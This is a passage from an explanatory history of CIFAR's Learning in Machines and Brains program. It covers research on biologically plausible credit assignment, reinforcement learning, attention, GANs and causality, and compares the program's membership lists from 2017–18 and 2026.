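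3. In the "target" phase, the image stays on while a teaching signal makes the correct output neuron fire at its maximum rate and silences the other nine. The hidden neuron then calculates a second number, αᵢ(target), in the same way.
4. The difference between the two numbers is the neuron's error signal. The weight from input j to hidden neuron i changes in proportion to [αᵢ(target) − αᵢ(forward)] σ′(Vᵢ) sⱼ, where sⱼ is the recent activity of the input.

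Suppose the image is a 9 and the "9" output is too weak in the forward phase. The teaching signal strengthens this output, which raises the apical voltage of every hidden neuron that gets positive feedback from it. Those neurons strengthen their connections from the active pixels, so they will respond more to similar images. This helps only if they also excite the "9" output. At first, whether they do is a matter of chance, but during the first pass through the training images the forward weights adapted to the feedback, which made the feedback useful. Guerguiev and colleagues proved that reducing the hidden layer's error also reduces the output error, provided the error is small enough and the forward and feedback connections roughly undo each other. They could not fully explain why the network learns to meet the second condition.

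The table shows the average error on the test digits after 60 passes.

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 8.3% |
| One hidden layer | 4.1% |
| One hidden layer, 80% of feedback weights set to zero and the rest enlarged | 3.7% |
| One hidden layer, feedback weights copied from forward weights | 3.6% |
| Two hidden layers | 3.2% |

Each of the first two hidden layers improved performance, which is the basic test of whether a method can assign credit through a network. A third brought no significant improvement. Guerguiev and colleagues' lowest error rate was about twice the 1.5% of ordinary backpropagation in Hinton's 2006 comparison, but they kept their network small and stopped training while it was still improving.

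They also compared the direction of the model's weight changes with the direction backpropagation would have produced. With so many weights, two unrelated directions are almost always about 90° apart. The angle started at about 90°, fell to about 65° and rose again to about 70°. It fell to about 35° when the feedback carried smooth firing rates instead of individual spikes, which means that much of the mismatch came from the noisiness of spikes.

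A further test supported the idea that the dendrites need to be separate. The model learned almost as well when apical voltage leaked into the cell body at one-twelfth the strength of the basal input, but much worse when the two had equal influence.

### Objections and later models

Guerguiev and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their model. It needs two distinct phases across the whole network. The error signal arises in the apical dendrite but has to change synapses on the basal dendrites, and the neuron must compare two events tens of milliseconds apart. They suggested that bursts of spikes could carry the signal within the cell and that a chemical signal or brain rhythm could mark the phases, but called these ideas speculative. Nobody knows whether the brain has a teaching signal like the one in the model.

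In *Branching into brains*, a commentary published with the paper, Shai and Larkum (2017) pointed to another gap. A brain also has to assign credit over time, for example when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. The model learns from one still image at a time and does not address this.

Earlier learning methods had also used two phases. In 2003 Sebastian Seung, now an advisor to the program, and Xiaohui Xie showed that one such method is equivalent to backpropagation when the feedback connections are weak. In 2017 Benjamin Scellier and Bengio published another, equilibrium propagation, in which a network settles once by itself and again with its output pushed toward the right answer. Bengio then worked with João Sacramento, Rui Ponte Costa and Walter Senn on a model without separate phases. In it, local inhibitory cells learn to cancel the expected feedback to the apical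 dendrites, and the remaining feedback is the error.

### Evidence from mice

Bengio, Lillicrap, Richards and Zylberberg then took part in an experiment with the Allen Institute in Seattle. Zylberberg, a Global Scholar from 2016 to 2018, has a doctorate in physics and moved his laboratory to York University in Toronto in 2019, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Joel Zylberberg*.

For *Responses to Pattern-Violating Visual Stimuli Evolve Differently Over Days* (2024), Gillon, Pina and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of 11 mice as they watched sequences of four images made of small striped patches, followed by a gray screen. In a normal sequence, the stripes kept roughly the same angle. After six days of normal sequences, the team began replacing the fourth image in about 7% of sequences with one whose stripes were turned by about 90°. Over three recording sessions on different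 days, cell bodies became less sensitive to the altered images, while apical dendrites became more sensitive.

This fits the idea that the two parts of a neuron handle different information. It is weak evidence about credit assignment, because the mice were only watching and had no task in which they could make errors. The team recorded only cell bodies or only dendrites in each mouse, so the opposite trends come from different animals. The team made the recordings public, and *Responses of pyramidal cell somata and apical dendrites in mouse visual cortex* (Gillon, Lecoq and colleagues, 2023) describes them.

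A group at MIT with no known connection to the program ran a more direct test. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues let six mice control a striped pattern on a screen with their brain activity. For each mouse, they chose two groups of four or five neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. They therefore knew what each neuron contributed to success, which is normally impossible.

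Apical signals, relative to those in the cell body, were stronger in the helpful neurons while the error was shrinking and in the unhelpful neurons while it was growing. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups in the same way, so the difference looks like the neuron-by-neuron teaching signal that the models require. When the team activated inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally.

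Activating those inhibitory cells also made the neurons active less often, which could have disrupted learning by itself. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses its size. Francioni and colleagues also could not tell whether the signals change synapses or only help control behavior from moment to moment. Still, they found the signals during the task, which favors models without a separate teaching phase over the 2017 version.

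### The question in 2026

Researchers still do not know how the brain assigns credit, as *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* stated in May 2025, and they disagree about where to look for the error signal. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, assigned the error signal to separate populations of error neurons, the kind of arrangement that Guerguiev and colleagues had considered unlikely.

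The search hasn't produced a replacement for backpropagation in machines either. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey from August 2026, found that no alternative matches backpropagation's combination of scale, range of uses and fit with existing hardware. A brain-like method could still accurately describe how brains learn without being the best choice for a computer chip.

Richards and Zylberberg have also worked on using AI to study the brain. They led a workshop on "neuro-foundation models", large models that would learn from many recordings of brain activity and then adapt to a new task with little extra data. According to CIFAR, which gives no date for the workshop, researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits discussed how large such models should be, what they could do and who would pay for them. In 2023, Richards and Eva Dyer, who is now a fellow, co-authored a paper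 on an early model of this kind trained on recordings from monkeys.

### Other members

The years below are those with a documented appointment, and "2026" refers to the July list.

| Name | Title and years documented | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh Wilson | Fellow, 2010 | Binocular rivalry and mathematical models of vision |
| Nikolaus Troje | Fellow, 2010 | How people recognize others from the way they move |
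| David Lowe | Fellow, 2010 | Matching objects across images taken from different viewpoints |
| David Fleet | Fellow, 2010; senior fellow, 2017–18 | Motion in video and tracking people |
| Yair Weiss | Senior fellow, 2017–18 | Probability models of vision, including illusions |
| Sebastian Seung | Advisor, 2017–18 and 2026 | Learning rules and maps of the brain's wiring |
| Aapo Hyvärinen | Associate fellow, 2017–18 | Separating mixed signals into independent sources |
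| Eero Simoncelli | Associate fellow, 2017–18 | Image statistics and perception |
| Terrence Sejnowski | Advisor, 2017–18 | Computational neuroscience; co-inventor of the Boltzmann machine |
| Pietro Perona | Advisor, 2017–18 | Recognizing categories of objects |
| James DiCarlo | Associate fellow, 2017–18 | Object recognition in primates, compared with deep networks |
| Ila Fiete | Senior fellow, 2017–18 | Memory and navigation in neural circuits |
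| Surya Ganguli | Associate fellow, 2017–18; fellow, 2026 | Theory of learning, using methods from physics |
| Konrad Körding | Associate fellow, 2017–18; co-director, 2026 | Movement, causality and the analysis of neural data |
| Rob Fergus | Senior fellow, 2017–18 | Object recognition and what image networks learn |
| Antonio Torralba | Associate fellow, 2017–18 | Understanding whole scenes |
| Josef Sivic | Senior fellow, 2017–18 | Searching and interpreting images and video |
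| Alison Gopnik | Fellow and advisor across two programs, 2026 | How children learn about causes |
| Andrew Saxe | Global Scholar, 2020–22; fellow, 2026 | Mathematical theory of learning in brains and networks |
| Eva Dyer | Global Scholar, 2022–24; fellow, 2026 | Machine learning for recordings of brain activity |
| Alona Fyshe | Fellow, 2026 | Language in brains and machines |

Fyshe was a Global Scholar in CIFAR's program on consciousness from 2016 to 2018. The current LMB page lists her among its own past scholars without showing that she moved between programs. During those years she worked with Zylberberg and Craig Chapman, another scholar in the consciousness program, on recording people's brain waves outside the usual laboratory conditions. They combined the recordings with eye and motion tracking and hoped eventually to study people doing everyday things at home.

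Gopnik's work concerns cause and effect, a subject of growing interest within the program. A system that only detects patterns may learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together without learning that opening an umbrella won't wet the street. Young children often work out such things by trying them. Members discussed causality at their December 2017 meeting, and in March 2020 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave the program US$475,000 for research on it.

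## Machine-learning researchers who joined later

By 2017–18 the program's members included specialists in choosing actions, language, and cause and effect, as well as vision. Few of them appear in records from its first decade, but those records are incomplete, so some may have joined earlier than they show.

### Sutton, Precup, Bellemare, White and Pineau

Assigning credit over time, which the 2017 dendrite model could not do, is a central problem in reinforcement learning. A chess program, for example, may lose because of a mistake it made 20 moves earlier. In 1988 Richard Sutton, now at the University of Alberta, published temporal-difference learning, a general method for handling such delays.

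The system keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it expects from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates how wrong the earlier estimate was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a robot looking for its charger expects a reward of 4 from the hallway. It moves to the kitchen, gets nothing on the way, and expects 10 from there. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. With α = 0.1, the hallway's value rises from 4 to 4.5, although the robot has not reached the charger yet. Over many trips, the value of the charger spreads back to the places that lead to it.

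In 1996 Terrence Sejnowski, who was an advisor to the program in 2017–18, and two colleagues proposed that the brain's dopamine-releasing cells send out a signal like δ. But one signal broadcast to the whole brain can't specify how each synapse should change, so the credit assignment problem remains.

Sutton became a fellow in 2015, according to CIFAR. He was no longer on the program's list in 2026. He and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning.

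Doina Precup of McGill University worked with Sutton and Satinder Singh on "options", which let a system plan with long actions, such as "go to the kitchen", instead of single movements. She was a senior fellow in 2017–18 and is now an associate fellow.

Marc Bellemare, also at McGill, helped turn Atari video games into a standard test of reinforcement learning. He later worked on predicting the whole range of possible rewards instead of their average. A guaranteed reward of 50 and a coin toss between 0 and 100 have the same average, but a cautious system should treat them differently. He was a fellow in 2017–18 and is now an associate fellow.

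Martha White of the University of Alberta joined after 2018 and is a fellow. She studies systems that keep learning while they are in use.

Joelle Pineau of McGill works on decisions made with incomplete or incorrect information, especially in robotics and health care. She told Kathryn Jezer-Morton of the *McGill Reporter* that her fellowship let her pursue riskier projects than ordinary grants usually fund, such as using AI to develop protocols for personalized medicine.

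Pineau was a senior fellow by September 2017, when Facebook chose her to head its new Montreal laboratory. Facebook also announced US$2.625 million over five years for the program and an AI chair at Mila, according to CNW's *Facebook announces major AI commitment to CIFAR* (2017). The company was thus helping to fund the program while employing Pineau and LeCun, one of the program's co-directors. Pineau is not on the 2026 list. She left Meta in 2025 and joined the Canadian AI company Cohere.

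### Kyunghyun Cho and attention

Kyunghyun Cho attended the program's summer school in 2013, when it had about 40 to 60 participants. He told Davidson that he decided at the school to work on deep learning full time (*Leading with generosity*, 2021).

That August he moved to Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, he recalled that Bengio gave him four possible topics. He chose machine translation, although he had no training in it. The idea of attention came from an intern, Dzmitry Bahdanau, who sketched it on paper one morning and had it working within three or four days.

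Bahdanau wanted to fix a weakness in earlier neural translators, which had to compress every sentence, whether it had five words or 50, into a fixed-length list of numbers. These translators used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state as they go. One network compressed the sentence into the list, and another generated the translation from it.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every word and let the translator choose among them at each step. To translate from English into French, their system works as follows:

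1. Two recurrent networks read the English sentence, one forward and one backward. Their states at word j together form an annotation hⱼ, which describes that word in its context.
2. Before the translator produces French word i, a small network compares the translator's current state, sᵢ₋₁, with each annotation. The result is a score, eᵢⱼ, for how relevant English word j is to the next French word.
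3. The system turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
4. It uses the weights to mix the annotations into a single context vector: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.
5. The translator chooses the next French word from cᵢ, the previous French word and its own state, and the process repeats.

If three English words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first word counts most, but the others still contribute. This helps with translating a phrase like "the man" into "l'homme". The French for "the" depends on the noun after it, so the translator needs both English words to choose the right article.

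No one has to label which English words correspond to which French ones. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the system.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the system on 3,003 sentences. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The systems used only the 30,000 most common words in each language, so the last column leaves out sentences with other words. Moses was a conventional phrase-based translation program.

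| System | Longest training sentence | All sentences | Known words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length list | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Fixed-length list | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | n/a | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The biggest gains were on long sentences. The fixed-length system's scores fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. One long test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-length system mistranslated this as "based on his state of health", while the attention system translated it correctly.

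Attention did not yet beat Moses on the full test, because rare words were still a problem. It also needed a score for every pair of source and output words. A 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation takes 1,600 scores, and doubling both lengths quadruples the number. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was acceptable for translation but might limit other uses. Attention spread anyway, and in 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, which relies on attention instead of recurrent networks and became the basis of modern language models.

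The program was connected to the 2014 paper through CIFAR's funding and through Bengio, the only author identified as a CIFAR senior fellow. Cho became a Global Scholar only in 2017, according to CIFAR's *Kyunghyun Cho*. He was a fellow by 2021 and is now an associate fellow. Bahdanau is on neither the 2017–18 nor the 2026 list, although he held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair by 2021.

### Courville, Bengio and generative adversarial networks

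Two members of the program, Aaron Courville and Bengio, helped develop generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN learns to produce new examples, such as images, that resemble its training data. It consists of two networks with opposing aims. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into images. The discriminator, D, sees both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. They compete over the quantity

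V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means the average over many examples. The discriminator tries to make V large by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator tries to make V small by fooling it.

If the generator stays fixed, the best possible discriminator gives an image a probability of being real equal to p(real) / [p(real) + p(generated)]. Here p(real) and p(generated) measure how common the image is in the real and generated data. An image three times as common in the real data gets a probability of 3/4, and the generator can use this signal to produce more images of that kind. In theory, training ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every image a probability of 1/2. That result assumes networks that can represent any function, and in practice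 GANs were often hard to train.

Courville and Bengio share credit for GANs with six co-authors. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) lists Ian Goodfellow, Jean Pouget-Abadie, Mehdi Mirza, Bing Xu, David Warde-Farley, Sherjil Ozair, Courville and Bengio, in that order. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last is often the head of the laboratory. Goodfellow was then a doctoral student in Montreal (BBVA OpenMind, *GAN the Rise of Imagination in Machines*), and Bauman (2025) calls him the inventor of GANs in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*.

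Goodfellow and colleagues thanked CIFAR for funding but identified only Bengio as a CIFAR senior fellow. Courville may not have joined yet. He was a fellow by 2017–18, and CIFAR's *Aaron Courville* still listed him as one in April 2024. By July 2026 the heading of CIFAR's profile listed only his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, although the text below it still described him as a fellow of the program. Goodfellow and the other five authors are on neither list.

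### Bernhard Schölkopf and causality

Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, first became known for his work on support vector machines, the main rivals of early deep networks. He later turned to causality. He chaired the program's advisory committee in 2017–18, then served as a fellow, and is an advisor again in 2026.

One of his projects used causal reasoning to find planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of a star, the star dims slightly, but small changes in the telescope can produce a similar effect. Stars far apart can't affect one another's brightness, so if many of them dim together, the telescope is the likely cause. Schölkopf and his colleagues therefore predicted each star's brightness from the others and subtracted the prediction, leaving the changes specific to that star.

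A correlation can also hide a real cause. Suppose doctors give a new treatment mostly to severe cases:

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 28 of 70 (40%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Mild cases | 27 of 30 (90%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| All cases | 55 of 100 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups. But across all 200 patients, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. A system that used only data on treatment and recovery would wrongly infer that the treatment does nothing.

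To find the effect, one asks what would happen if everyone received the treatment:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σₛ P(recovery | treatment, s) P(s)

Here s is the severity of the illness, and "do" means that someone imposes the treatment instead of observing who gets it. Half the patients are severe cases, so the answer is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. The same calculation without treatment gives 45%.

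This works only if nothing besides severity affects both who gets treated and who recovers. The order also matters, and severity comes before treatment. If s were something the treatment changed, such as blood pressure a week later, the same formula could remove part of the real effect. You can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

A system that learns from images faces a further difficulty, because its data don't include a variable called "severity". It has to infer the relevant variables from the pixels as well as work out how they affect one another, which researchers call causal representation learning. Schölkopf, Bengio, Stefan Bauer (now a fellow of the program) and four others wrote a widely read paper on it in 2021.

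In March 2020, CIFAR announced the Sloan Foundation's US$475,000 grant for work on this problem. *CIFAR receives grant from Alfred P. Sloan Foundation to support AI research* (Davidson, 2020) describes the aim as building models that can perform several tasks in several environments with the same data. The announcement still named LeCun as co-director, so he left that post between then and March 2022.

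The Sloan Foundation's own record, *Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2019), dates the grant a year earlier, names Bengio as the investigator and does not mention Schölkopf. The money was for six research grants of $50,000 each, with the remaining $175,000 for an interdisciplinary conference and other costs. The record also says that neither machine learning nor classical statistics can be used even to ask whether one thing causes another. That goes too far, since statisticians had used randomized trials to answer such questions for decades.

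Interest in causality continued after the announcement. Cho told Davidson in 2021 that the program was paying more and more attention to it. At a CIFAR workshop in June 2024, Schölkopf spoke on what makes a representation causal and Simon Lacoste-Julien on when a system can recover causal variables from data. Bauer led a panel on the subject, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *CIFAR Workshop* (2024). That month, Sandusky reported in *Racing for Cause* (2024) that AI systems still had trouble working out causes.

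### Other members

The table covers the remaining machine-learning members. A dash means that the person has no current appointment on that list.

| Name | 2017–18 list | July 2026 list | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal Vincent | Associate fellow | Associate fellow | Autoencoders that learn by repairing damaged inputs |
| Simon Lacoste-Julien | Fellow | Associate fellow | Optimization and causal representation learning |
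| Léon Bottou | Advisor | Associate fellow | Training on large datasets; causality |
| Francis Bach | Senior fellow | – | Theory of optimization |
| Mark Schmidt | Associate fellow | – | Faster training methods |
| Zaid Harchaoui | Associate fellow | – | Statistical learning and optimization |
| Christopher Williams | Associate fellow | – | Probability models, including models of visual scenes |
| Honglak Lee | Associate fellow | – | Learning features from unlabeled data |
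| Christopher Manning | Associate fellow | – | Language processing |
| Pieter Abbeel | Advisor | – | Robots that learn |
| Graham Taylor | Global Scholar | – | Computer vision, including its use in monitoring biodiversity |
| Chelsea Finn | – | Associate fellow | Robots that learn new tasks from little data |
| Stefan Bauer | – | Fellow (scholar 2020–22) | Causal learning |
| Benjamin Rosman | – | Fellow (scholar 2022–24) | Reusing skills in robotics and reinforcement learning |
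| Lerrel Pinto | – | Fellow | Teaching robots to handle objects |
| Nikolay Malkin | – | Fellow | Reasoning under uncertainty with generative models |
| Simon Kornblith | – | Associate fellow | Comparing what different networks learn |
| Marzyeh Ghassemi | – | – (scholar 2020–22) | Machine learning in health care |
| Emma Pierson | – | – (scholar 2022–24) | Health and social inequality |
| Kelsey Allen | – | Global Scholar | Physical reasoning and tool use |
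| Erin Grant | – | Global Scholar | Theories of learning in people and networks |
| Quentin Bertrand | – | Global Scholar | Optimization and generative models |

Some of the newcomers already had ties to earlier members. Kornblith had co-written a 2020 paper with Hinton on a method for learning from unlabeled images, and Malkin had worked with Bengio in Montreal.

Kornblith, Pinto and Malkin probably joined in 2025 or 2026. The list on CIFAR's website seems to run from the newest appointments to the oldest, and these three come just before the people who joined in 2024.

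### The 2018 and 2026 lists compared

The July 2026 list has 30 directors, fellows and advisors. Eighteen of them were also on the 2017–18 list, two as scholars, and 12 were not. With the three current scholars included, 15 of the 33 people are new since the 2017–18 list.

Turnover looks higher when counted forward from 2017–18, because the program has shrunk. It had 47 people that year, including three scholars, and 29 of the 47 no longer hold an appointment.

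The 12 newcomers are Bauer, Dyer, Finn, Fyshe, Gopnik, Kornblith, Lillicrap, Malkin, Pinto, Rosman, Saxe and White. Five of them had been Global Scholars.

The mix of subjects has also changed, although sorting people by their main subject involves some judgment. In 2017–18, nine of the 44 directors, fellows and advisors worked mainly on vision: DiCarlo, Fergus, Fleet, Olshausen, Perona, Simoncelli, Sivic, Torralba and Weiss. None of them is on the 2026 list. The number working mainly on reinforcement learning or robotics rose from five of 44 in 2017–18 to seven of 30 in 2026 (Bellemare, Finn, Lillicrap, Pinto, Precup, Rosman and White).

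Links with companies also appear to have grown. The 2017–18 list shows a company or OpenAI (then a nonprofit) as an employer for six of the 44, or 14%. CIFAR's July 2026 list shows a company for nine of the 30, or 30%.

| | 2017–18 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company and university or institute | Hinton, Larochelle | Bellemare, Bottou, Lacoste-Julien, Larochelle, LeCun, Precup, Seung |
| Company or OpenAI only | Bottou, LeCun, Memisevic, Sutskever | Kornblith, Lillicrap |

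Part of the increase comes from a change in how CIFAR recorded people's jobs. The older list usually gave one employer per person, while the newer one often gives several. For example, the older list has Precup only at McGill, but another page of the same CIFAR report also places her at DeepMind. The older list also omits Pineau's job at Facebook. Counting those two jobs raises the 2017–18 share to 18%, and other members may have had company jobs that the list omits. Cho, then a scholar and so outside this count, worked at Facebook from 2017 to 2020, according to ICLR's *Kyunghyun Cho*.

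Correcting the out-of-date employers on the 2026 list also raises its share. Larochelle no longer counts, but de Freitas and Welling do, because they have company jobs that the list omits. Cho also counts, because he has a post at the biotechnology company Genentech, according to Vector Institute's *Kyunghyun Cho*. That makes 11 of the 30, or 37%. The share has probably risen since 2018, but it is unclear by how much. However, the number of people listed with a company and no university or institute fell from four to two.
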